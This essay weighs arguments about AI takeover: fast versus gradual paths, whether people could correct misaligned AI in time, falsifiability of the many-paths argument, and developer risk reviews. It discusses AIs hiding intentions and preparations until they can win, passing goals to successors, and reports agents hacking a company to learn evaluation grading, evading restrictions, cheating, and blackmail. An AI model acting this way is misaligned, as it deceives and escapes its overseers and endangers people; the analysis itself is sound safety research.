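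Governments could do little in 23 days beyond what they had already arranged. After China first reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases at the end of 2019, the World Health Organization took 30 days to declare an international emergency. In three years, governments could build machines of their own, cut off the group's supply of chips, negotiate an alliance or attack its data centers. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its creation to the first atomic test.

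The calculation also applies to regulation. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's scenario imagined ten equally strong power blocs, nine of which restrict AI. If the resources for a takeover double every week, the nine blocs' restrictions delay it by only about four weeks, because the tenth soon makes up the difference. If they double every year, the delay is more than three years. The participant doubted that weekly doubling was possible starting from current technology, because an AI would have to go through many intermediate technologies first, and even shipping parts takes days.

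### Fast, intermediate and gradual takeover

Another participant in that discussion divided takeovers into three types. In a fast takeover, an AI becomes extremely capable and independent of people almost at once. In an intermediate one, it improves over a longer period and gains partial independence, perhaps by helping a country that nobody else can conquer. In a gradual one, AI systems make people irrelevant until nobody can turn them all off. The participant considered the intermediate type most likely and expected it to resemble a cold war, with people and controlled AIs on one side and people allied with a hostile AI on the other.

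The fast type assumes both that an AI's intelligence grows quickly and that the AI then quickly gains physical power. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the first part in the older scenario, where a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. If nanotechnology is infeasible, an AI might still become superintelligent in a week, but it would then spend years acquiring factories. Pimpale thinks even the growth in intelligence would take months to years with language models. If so, the first project to reach superintelligence would probably have close competitors, which makes a decisive advantage less likely.

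Fast, intermediate and gradual takeovers call for different responses. Participants suggested that only a halt beforehand could prevent a fast takeover, because nobody could pass a law while it was happening. In an intermediate one, governments with more resources could keep up in weapons by using AI that was less efficient but that they could control. In a gradual one, people would need assistants they could trust and enough understanding to check the assistants' work. One participant thought that the measures useful against Yudkowsky's scenario hardly overlapped with those useful against Christiano's gradual one.

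A successful objection to nanotechnology should therefore change what people prepare for, even if it barely changes the total risk. It makes the fast type, where nearly everything depends on acting in advance, less likely. In the other types, people could still change the rules along the way, although participants warned that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might talk governments out of doing so. One participant added a fourth possibility, a catastrophe without a takeover, in which two coalitions each believe they can win and fight a war that permanently destroys complex supply chains.

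### Whether people could correct the problem in time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI. The engineers' methods have to work before the AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and they cannot be tested under the conditions that matter. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that can easily conquer the world. Its example is Microsoft, which can't be switched off like a tool but couldn't wipe out humanity either. AIs at that level could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people could observe problems and correct them.

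Barnett and colleagues, who founded a company that aims to automate work, also argue that language models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to captive dragons. How fast the dragons grow makes no difference, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

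A refutation of nanotechnology helps this argument, because an AI that needs factories may spend years in the middle of the continuum. An AI that could turn intelligence into physical power within weeks would pass through the middle too quickly for anyone to learn much. But Microsoft itself is a poor model of the danger, because it depends on employees who could refuse to take part in a coup and would probably talk about it.

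The main reply, from Yudkowsky, is that an AI that understands its situation will behave well until it expects to win, so its developers will have no hostile behavior to correct. He gave a better than even chance that there would first be a stage in which an AI has noticed the advantages of taking over but not yet the need to hide this. But he expects the operators to explain away what they see, and then to take the AI's later silence as proof that their latest training method worked. Karnofsky describes a milder version of this problem, in which training makes bad behavior much rarer and the method seems to work "as far as anyone can tell".

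This reply works well if the AI has to hide only its intentions, and much less well if it also has to hide its preparations. To hide an intention, the AI only has to say and do the right things, and there is no factory for anyone to discover. If its preparations consist of making products that people want, as in AI 2027, it can take its time and work openly. But if it needs a weapons plant or a secret workforce, it must also hide objects and payments, and keep people from telling each other what they have noticed.

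A takeover plan is also harder to sustain the longer it takes. An AI that could finish in weeks might carry out the plan itself. One that needed five years of robot production would probably not remain in use that long, since developers now replace their leading models several times a year. It would have to pass its goals on to successors that people had trained, or rely on each new model independently arriving at similar ones. Passing goals on may be possible if AIs do much of the work of training other AIs, but depending on successors gives people many more opportunities to interrupt the plan, perhaps without ever knowing about it.

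### Failed attempts as warnings

titotal, the physicist who reviewed the research on diamondoid machines, expects early AIs that want to take over to be bad at it. All humans have flaws and all complex programs have bugs. Developers remove the ones that hurt performance at an AI's job, but an AI's job is not conquering the world, and flaws that matter only for that could survive. Most hostile AIs would then try too early and lose.

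Each failed attempt would make the next one harder. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, titotal argues, governments would tighten security and monitor the methods it had used, and much more money would go into safety research. The argument depends on the world's defenses improving faster than the AIs do. If every hostile AI faced a thousand equally powerful safe ones, making all of them more capable would not help the hostile one. Ten million deaths would already be a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, so this protection against takeover could come after terrible harm.

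A commenter objected that companies will train AIs in much of what a takeover requires, including planning, persuasion, computer security and running large organizations. Managing a multinational corporation has more in common with controlling humanity than chess does. The objection is a good answer to the claim that takeover lies outside an AI's training, but it does not show that an AI would succeed on its first try at a task it could not practice. A takeover using robots and armies could also go wrong in more ways than a single release of nanomachines.

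Competition could also make AIs strike before they are ready. Let p be an AI's chance of success today, q its chance if it finishes preparing, and r the chance that in the meantime a rival defeats it or its developer replaces it. An AI that cares only about winning should attack now if:

p > (1 − r) × q

An AI with a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance in two years should wait unless r is above about 83%. Sotala pointed out the same incentive, and in one of his scenarios many weak AIs attack despite a low chance of success because they expect stronger ones to appear. Slower paths increase r because they leave more time for something to go wrong, so they make early, failed attempts more likely.

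One critic doubted that such attempts would change much, arguing that an AI strikes early because it expects a more powerful AI soon. If that AI is hostile, people have little time to use the warning, and if it is friendly, they didn't need one. This overlooks that the warning can affect which kind people build next, and whether they build it at all. Still, a warning is most useful when progress is slow enough for somebody to act on it.

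People may not act even if they have time. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that COVID-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and American institutions had changed very little. He expected agencies to treat an AI disaster as a chance to enlarge their budgets. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a scenario of gradual failure, small accidents happen regularly and some kill people, but none is serious enough to justify bigger measures, and the benefits of AI still seem to outweigh the harms. These accounts support the view that warnings can be wasted. They are less persuasive about an open attempt by AI to seize power, because that would be a far clearer signal than a pandemic or a faulty product, and people tend to respond more strongly to an enemy than to an accident.

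Karnofsky doubts that the warnings would be so clear. He compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution. There are some signs beforehand, but people avoid doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together, and then they go quickly from "not fighting" to "fighting". AIs could do the same, in which case people would learn little from scattered incidents about what was coming.

The comparison is better evidence that a takeover could start suddenly than that it would succeed. Roughly half of the coups attempted since 1950 failed, although the plotters chose the moment and thought they could win. A reader of Karnofsky's essay observed that people can start fighting just as suddenly, and that nearly all of them would have the same reason to oppose an AI takeover, whereas a civil war divides them. The reader admitted that humanity's record of cooperation is far from perfect. Karnofsky's reply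 also assumes that many AIs can coordinate in secret, and on a slower path they would have to do so for years.

### Whether the world would adapt first

Another argument for safety is that people will have adapted their defenses by the time an AI can carry out the most dangerous attacks. One critic of Yudkowsky accused him of imagining a superintelligence in a world otherwise like that of 2024. The critic expects nanotechnology to arrive in stages and spread through many companies, after several other technologies have transformed society. By then, human minds might run on machines that no biological virus could infect. This example is at least as speculative as nanotechnology, but the argument does not depend on it, because better air filters and faster tests would also count as adaptation.

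If nanotechnology is ruled out, defenders can adapt more easily because they face a shorter and more familiar list of threats. Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to reach technologies that people already foresee before it reaches ones they don't, and gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells foresaw the danger, though he got the mechanism wrong. Governments that know an AI might use pathogens, drones or hacked power stations can start preparing defenses now.

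But Christiano warned that as people adapt, they also come to depend on AI. Sotala noted that an AI that had gained power gradually could still find a way later to become far more powerful suddenly.

Of all the replies, this one relies least on concealment. Everybody can see that a bank or an army is relying more on AI, and each step may be sensible on its own. A slower takeover gives people more time to respond, but growing dependence can offset that advantage by making the response more disruptive. A country that could have switched off its AI systems with a week of disruption might, five years later, be unable to feed its cities without them. A government could avoid this by requiring manual controls and trained staff, but it would have to keep paying for them while the AI seemed to work well.

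### Whether a slow start can still end in dominance

A slower takeover gives rivals time to keep up with the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might still pull far enough ahead to dominate. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He observed that, several times since that revolution began, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. In 1870, for example, a modern warship could have sunk fleets of the wooden ships that had dominated naval warfare a generation before. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years.

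Leads of that size are common in technology. A leading project could keep its discoveries to itself while using everything that others published, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thought leaks would not speed up as much as research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to dominate. He answered the objection that the others would form a coalition by saying that sharing AI research is harder than agreeing on a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

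Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead and the world produces 100 ideas a year, so the project leads by one year. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas amount to a lead of about five weeks. The leader can keep its lead in time only if its stock of ideas that others lack grows as fast as everyone's progress, which is difficult if most of its progress comes from discoveries open to all. Acceleration therefore tends to shrink a lead, which is close to the opposite of what he had claimed.

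He still thought dominance was possible if progress was very uneven, for example if one company did about 30% of the important research. That company would not have to defeat a country in a war. An AI it had built might first gain control of the company, which might then use its technology to help it gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns. The AI would need a much smaller lead than one attacking from outside. But people would have to keep mistaking its aims for the company's, while competitors, journalists and employees had years to discover the difference.

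## Whether an argument with many paths can be refuted

Critics have found problems with every path to AI takeover described so far, and defenders have responded by repairing the path or switching to another. Some critics conclude that the argument is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it. People use the word for three different complaints, and a defender can deserve one without the others.

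### Three complaints

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim has to rule something out, as "All swans are white" rules out a black swan. He put unrestricted claims that something exists, such as "There is a white raven somewhere", outside science, because nobody can search all of space and time to refute them. "Some path to takeover would work" has the same form, so a critic can show that ten paths fail without contradicting it.

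Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought this too strict, because scientists are often right to defend a good theory against its first failures. He judged such a defense by whether it led to new knowledge. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position. Mercury strayed too, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the successful prediction, proposed another planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it in 1915. Lakatos called a research program progressive if its repairs predict new facts, and degenerating if each repair only accounts for the latest failure. Critics of the takeover argument complain that its defenders add a path whenever one is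 refuted.

The remaining complaint is vagueness. A theory may have observable consequences, but if its steps are too vague, nobody can tell whether an observation is consistent with them.

The many-paths reply has a mixed record on Lakatos's test. In 2013, leplen and others were already naming ordinary means of takeover, ten years before titotal reviewed the laboratory work on diamond, so the reply's defenders did not invent every alternative just to escape objections. Karnofsky's version replaced nanotechnology with estimates of computing power and numbers of AIs, which anyone can compare with what happens. Yudkowsky's move from diamond to algae looks worse, because it avoided the objections to diamond but predicted nothing a biologist could look for in the meantime.

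New scenarios still appear, and some make predictions. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor 2026) describes AIs that are excellent at narrow tasks such as hacking but bad at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. They might carry out dangerous steps of a takeover that has no plausible chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before AIs that seek power competently, so it would count against the scenario if the first serious attempt were well judged. But the scenario is about harm from failed attempts, and it does not add a new way for a takeover to succeed.

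### The charge against claims about motives

Barnett and colleagues published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025 in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They mainly criticize the book's argument that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict and that are very unlikely to match human ones. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for a theory of training that also makes testable predictions about today's systems. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

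Barnett and colleagues do consider the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer, a list of six kinds of bad behavior. It includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think "alien drives" would produce such behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail and cheat, and that Hitler was human, so the list fits human drives better. They also reject the idea that an AI's friendliness is hardly any evidence about its motives. They argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without a specific reason.

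The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because many people have brought cookies to an office and almost none of them were poisoners. There is no such record of AIs that could have taken over and chose not to. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, pointed out that no known AI could survive without people or take over, so an AI that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing. If so, both sides should expect friendly behavior for now. That behavior is still some evidence against hostile motives, because if such motives were common, some AIs with poor judgment would presumably act on them too soon.

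The essay remarks that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That remains true, but the events of 2026 complicate it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated that same summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

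These incidents fit the expectation that AIs will gather resources for purposes their developers did not choose, but they fit the opposing view about as well. Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by unintended means, as one of the most plausible future risks. Breaking into a company to learn how a test is graded is large-scale reward hacking. The incidents are therefore good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but they don't help much in deciding which theory of AI motives is right.

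An AI's motives belong to C, the premises that all paths share. If Barnett and colleagues are right about motives, C becomes much less likely and the list of paths hardly matters. If they are wrong, their argument about motives is no use in judging whether an AI could win with robots or hired workers. Their standard of evidence still applies to claims about future means, which are also more credible if they follow from a theory that predicts something about present systems. Claims about means meet this standard better than claims about motives do, because researchers can measure how well today's models break into networks and change people's minds, and analysts count the robots that factories ship. The complaint about explaining everything after the fact also applies to anyone who presented nanotechnology as the expected route and called it an example only after critics attacked it.

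### Asking for predictions in advance

One forum critic had made a similar complaint before the essay appeared. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that a model good enough to justify that confidence should also produce surprising predictions about the years before the disaster, so that others could check it in time. He did not accept Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between.

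That answer is sometimes correct. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Another participant gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who expected people to fly because birds do, centuries before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like.

These examples support Yudkowsky less than they seem to. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched many similar atoms decay. Leonardo could tell from birds that flight was possible, but not whether people would take 40 years or 400 to achieve it. Another participant observed that good long-range forecasts nearly always come with shorter-range ones. A climate forecast for 2100 implies something about 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see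 it before then. It is reasonable to expect a few predictions about intermediate events, though not a prediction about every one.

Paul Christiano made a prediction of this kind in 2022, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Christiano takes the risk of takeover seriously, but he thought Yudkowsky's stories described what would happen if somebody were magically handed an extremely powerful AI, and were not a coherent account of how AI would really develop. Because companies train their models to do impressive things, he expected that before any AI could build molecular machines, earlier ones would have publicly done things almost as impressive. By then, other AIs would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. A superintelligence that emerged from an obscure project and went straight to nanotechnology would refute Christiano's account. It is harder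 to say what would refute the story he criticized, because an AI that hides its abilities until the end leaves nothing to observe.

One participant in the forum discussion used probability theory to answer the charge that no evidence could count against the argument. For any possible observation E:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not E) × P(T given not E)

Suppose someone gives takeover a 40% chance and thinks some event E is as likely as not. If seeing E would raise their estimate to 50%, then failing to see E has to lower it to 30%. So anyone whose confidence rose when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face should have lost some confidence if the summer had passed without incident. Defenders who say that events have strengthened their case cannot also say that nothing observable before a takeover bears on it. This arithmetic does not show that they actually adjust their estimates in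 both directions. The best evidence that they do would be a list, written beforehand, of what would change their minds.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

MIRI's researchers have long compared a superintelligence to a chess master. A beginner cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but can be almost certain of losing to it. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing which path it will take.

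In chess, this confidence has a measurable basis. The Elo rating system estimates a player's expected score from the difference d between the player's rating and the opponent's, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. These ratings come from past games, and no AI has one against humanity because that contest has never taken place. Tests of hacking and persuasion are a partial substitute, but nobody knows how to combine their results into an estimate of an AI's chance of winning.

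The forum critic thought the comparison seemed strong only because it left so much out. It assumes that one side can win only if the other loses, that all the AIs form one player and all the people another, and that the AI wants to play. It also does not define winning, which could mean killing everyone or ending up with more resources.

A more important difference for the many-paths reply is that chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with few possessions against people who own nearly everything. Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it began with only a king and a few pawns. A better player can make up for some missing pieces, but how many depends on what the remaining pieces can do. Similarly, whether superior intelligence makes up for a lack of factories and soldiers depends on what an AI could do without them, which is what people dispute when they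 argue about paths. The chess comparison is a good reason not to demand the exact plan, but it gives no reason to believe that a winning plan exists from the AI's starting position.

### Lowering the probability of an existence claim

Popper's point about white ravens also applies to some respectable physics. Nobody can refute the claim that protons decay, because their lifetime might be longer than any experiment could detect. But the simplest theory that predicted decay also predicted a rough lifetime, and physicists ruled that theory out in the 1980s by watching thousands of tonnes of water and seeing no protons decay. This result weakened the support for the general claim without refuting it.

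The same reasoning applies to paths. Let e be the probability that a workable path exists, and s the probability that a search would have found it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a path exists is:

e × (1 − s) / (1 − e × s)

If e is 50% and the search had an 80% chance of finding a path if one exists, failing to find one lowers e to about 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance, failing lowers e to about 47%. RAND's failure to find a sure way for AI to kill everyone is closer to the second case, because a small team considered three means and was looking for plans that a much more capable mind might devise.

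Defenders of the many-paths reply have been looking for a path to takeover that doesn't need nanotechnology since at least 2013. None of the paths they have proposed leads to lasting control without a superintelligence, untested machines or years of human cooperation. Because they were trying to find such a path, their failure is some evidence against an easy one, though it doesn't show that none exists.

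### Paths that nobody has named

Even after critics have answered every path on the list, a defender can still say that a superintelligence would think of another path. Critics can't examine that path as they can examine robots or hired workers, because nobody has said what it is.

The effect of refuting the named paths depends on how likely it is that a path nobody has named would work. In the invented example, there was about a 60% chance that at least one of the four named paths worked, given C. Adding an independent 10% chance of a working unnamed path raises the total to 64%, and refuting all four named paths then lowers it to 10%. If the chance of a working unnamed path is 90%, the total starts at 96%, and refuting all four lowers it only to 90%. For someone who accepts the 90% estimate, the named paths were never an important reason to expect takeover. Their belief depends on a general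 claim that much greater intelligence finds a way to win, and that claim needs its own evidence.

There is some evidence that dangerous paths can exist that nobody has listed. In 1900, nobody could have listed nuclear fission among the ways to destroy a city. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised AISI's Zero Energy network, where nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Capable attackers do find openings that defenders did not know about. But software is an unusually favorable case, because an attacker can try thousands of things in an hour using few resources, and someone building a new machine or staging a coup can't do that.

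Some objections also apply to paths that no one has named. Someone would still have to build and test an unknown machine, and an AI that used an unknown weapon to kill everyone would still need something to keep its power stations running. If a critic refutes a path for a reason this general, the estimate for unnamed paths should fall as well, but it should hardly change if the reason is that carbon atoms stick to a germanium tip. An AI's plan could also meet obstacles that no one has foreseen, which would help the defense. The Nanofactory Collaboration, for example, did not plan on tool tips that fused with one another.

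An open-ended possibility can therefore justify a general precaution, such as limiting the resources an AI can obtain or not building it at all, but it cannot support a date or a claim about speed. It also cannot support the prediction that everyone dies and the AI survives, because nobody can check whether an unnamed path would replace human labor.

### Attacking what every path needs

A critic who showed that C was false would not have to examine the paths at all. Defenders have published their versions of the shared premises, so the target is available. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, list four claims about the danger, where ASI means artificial superintelligence:

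- AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level.
- ASI is very likely to behave as if it has goals.
- It is very likely to pursue the wrong ones.
- It would be lethally dangerous to build an ASI with the wrong goals.

The first three belong to C, and refuting any of them would remove most of the risk whether or not nanotechnology was refuted. The dispute about paths concerns only the fourth. Bensinger and colleagues also commit to a rough date. In August 2025 they wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so the absence of such AI in 2045 would count against their view.

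S.K. wrote that people could reject Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only if enormously powerful minds were impossible, if it were easy to align them by testing weaker systems, or if it were easy to transfer good values from one AI to the next. S.K. thought the first very unlikely and saw no known way to do the other two. All three conditions concern C, and researchers could make progress on the last two before anybody builds a superintelligence. But a method may work on every system weak enough to test and fail on the first one that isn't, so the most informative test might come too late to be useful.

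Some objections to C apply only temporarily. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that for now this gap protects people from a sudden takeover. He contrasts these agents with Waymo's self-driving cars, which the company spent more than a decade making reliable before it opened a fully driverless service to the public. By June 2026 the cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads. An unreliable AI would have trouble with any long plan, whether it used robots, bribes or stolen passwords. Researchers can measure reliability, so the objection is testable. But Skorburg does not expect the gap to last, and when it closes, the objection will no longer apply to any of the paths.

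Critics can also attack a family of paths rather than a single path or all of them. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that an AI seizing power by force would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, convince armies not to fight, or combine these approaches. Every path that uses existing weapons requires the military to have handed control of them to AI. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He also expects the military to change slowly, since the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

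Unlike answering one scenario at a time, this way of arguing also covers members of the family that nobody has described. It works well against scenarios in which an AI seizes existing weapons in the near future. It is weaker against persuasion, which requires no new equipment, and slow procurement in peacetime is a poor guide to what a country would do if it thought it was losing a war. Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable but argues that an AI is unlikely to get past all of them. This form of argument is sound, but like any argument from a long chain of conditions, it has to account for stages an AI could skip and for causes that several stages share.

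A partial success against C might not change what people should do. S.K. observed that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would still be wrong to build it before reducing the danger. Critics who lower the probability of extinction from near-certainty to 20% have therefore refuted the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without refuting the case for caution.

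### Versions that could turn out false

Of the three complaints, vagueness is the easiest to remedy. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares seldom define their concepts and explain them through allegory instead. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is itself a story, and one of its three parts follows a fictional AI called Sable. S.K. called the metaphors an unfortunate quirk and restated the chapters' claims in a few plain sentences. Claims about paths can also be made precise enough to fail:

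| Usual claim | A version that could turn out false |
|---|---|
| An AI could hire the people it needs | When an AI openly asks 10,000 people to help it gain power, more of them agree than report it |
| An AI could hack its way to control | An AI keeps its hold on a large company's network for a month after the owners discover it |
| Robots could replace workers | By 2032, fewer than a million people could keep the world's AI systems running |
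| An AI could build nanotechnology or something like it | A billion expert-level AIs with 1,000 laboratories could build a specified self-copying machine within five years |

The third row uses Ajeya Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs, which she guesses is in the tens of millions. If it is 30 million now, it would have to halve about every ten months to reach 10,000 within ten years, and at that rate it would be below three million after three years. The fall need not be steady, since one good general-purpose robot might replace many kinds of worker at once. But if AI kept improving for several years and the count barely moved, that would be evidence for Timothy Lee's view that too many small jobs in too many places still need people. The count would have to be an estimate of the minimum number of people required, since the number the industry employs could rise simply because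 the industry was growing.

Dated scenarios can be checked in a similar way. AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If most of those are humanoids, humanoid shipments would have to double slightly faster than once every four months from Counterpoint's latest count to reach that rate in time. Over the past year, they doubled every five or six months. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AI will speed up production, so the slower current growth does not yet refute it. Missing the date would count against the scenario's timing and somewhat against the industrial path, but very little against the claim that some path exists.

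Epoch AI's proposal to estimate development times under explicit assumptions would help with technologies that nobody has built, where there is nothing to count. The assumptions would cover both the AIs and the equipment they control, and researchers would vary them to see which ones change the answer.

Suppose, for example, that the specified nanotechnological machine needs 200 rounds of design and testing, and that each round takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before. Development would then take nearly eight years. More laboratories would allow more tests in each round but would not shorten the sequence. AIs that learned twice as much from each round might finish in about four years. These numbers are invented. At present, critics and defenders mostly argue about whether a superintelligence "could do it". If they filled in their own numbers, they would find out whether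 they disagreed about the number of rounds, the length of a round, or how much a better mind can learn from one.

Epoch AI cites two successes in reply to the objection that such studies never work. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits that it selected these cases and that the record might look worse if the failures were visible. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is a study of the same general kind, without assumptions about AI, and people still dispute what it established more than thirty years later. Calculations can show that a design breaks no known physical law, but they show less reliably that someone could build it.

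The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by starting with the billion expert-level AIs. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. Even if the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might succeed, so a defender could still appeal to them. But the defender's claim would then clearly depend on abilities beyond those of any human expert, and a critic would know what to argue against.

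### The burden on the other side

The many-paths reply succeeds if even one path works, so anyone who argues that an AI is safe because it is too weak to take over has to show that every path fails. This is a conjunctive argument, and confidence in its conclusion falls with each path that has to be ruled out. Someone who is 99% sure that each of ten independent paths is closed should be only about 90% sure that all ten are.

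AI developers are now in this position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models as of July are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without getting caught). It separately claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The argument needs something like that second claim, because ruling out every path on a list gives no assurance if the list omits an important one. The report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

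METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the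 reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If limited capability is the reason for thinking a model is safe, it has to be shown again for each new model, and showing it is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish a limit. METR still thought that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended work. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they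 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

A developer, like a critic, can lighten this burden by focusing on requirements that the paths share. If a model cannot carry out a plan lasting several weeks, or cannot hide what it is doing from a competent monitor, it will fail on most paths, including many that nobody has thought of. Gradual delegation would remain possible, because it requires neither a plan nor concealment. The developer also has to show that the model really lacks the ability and is not merely performing badly on the test. Another limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.
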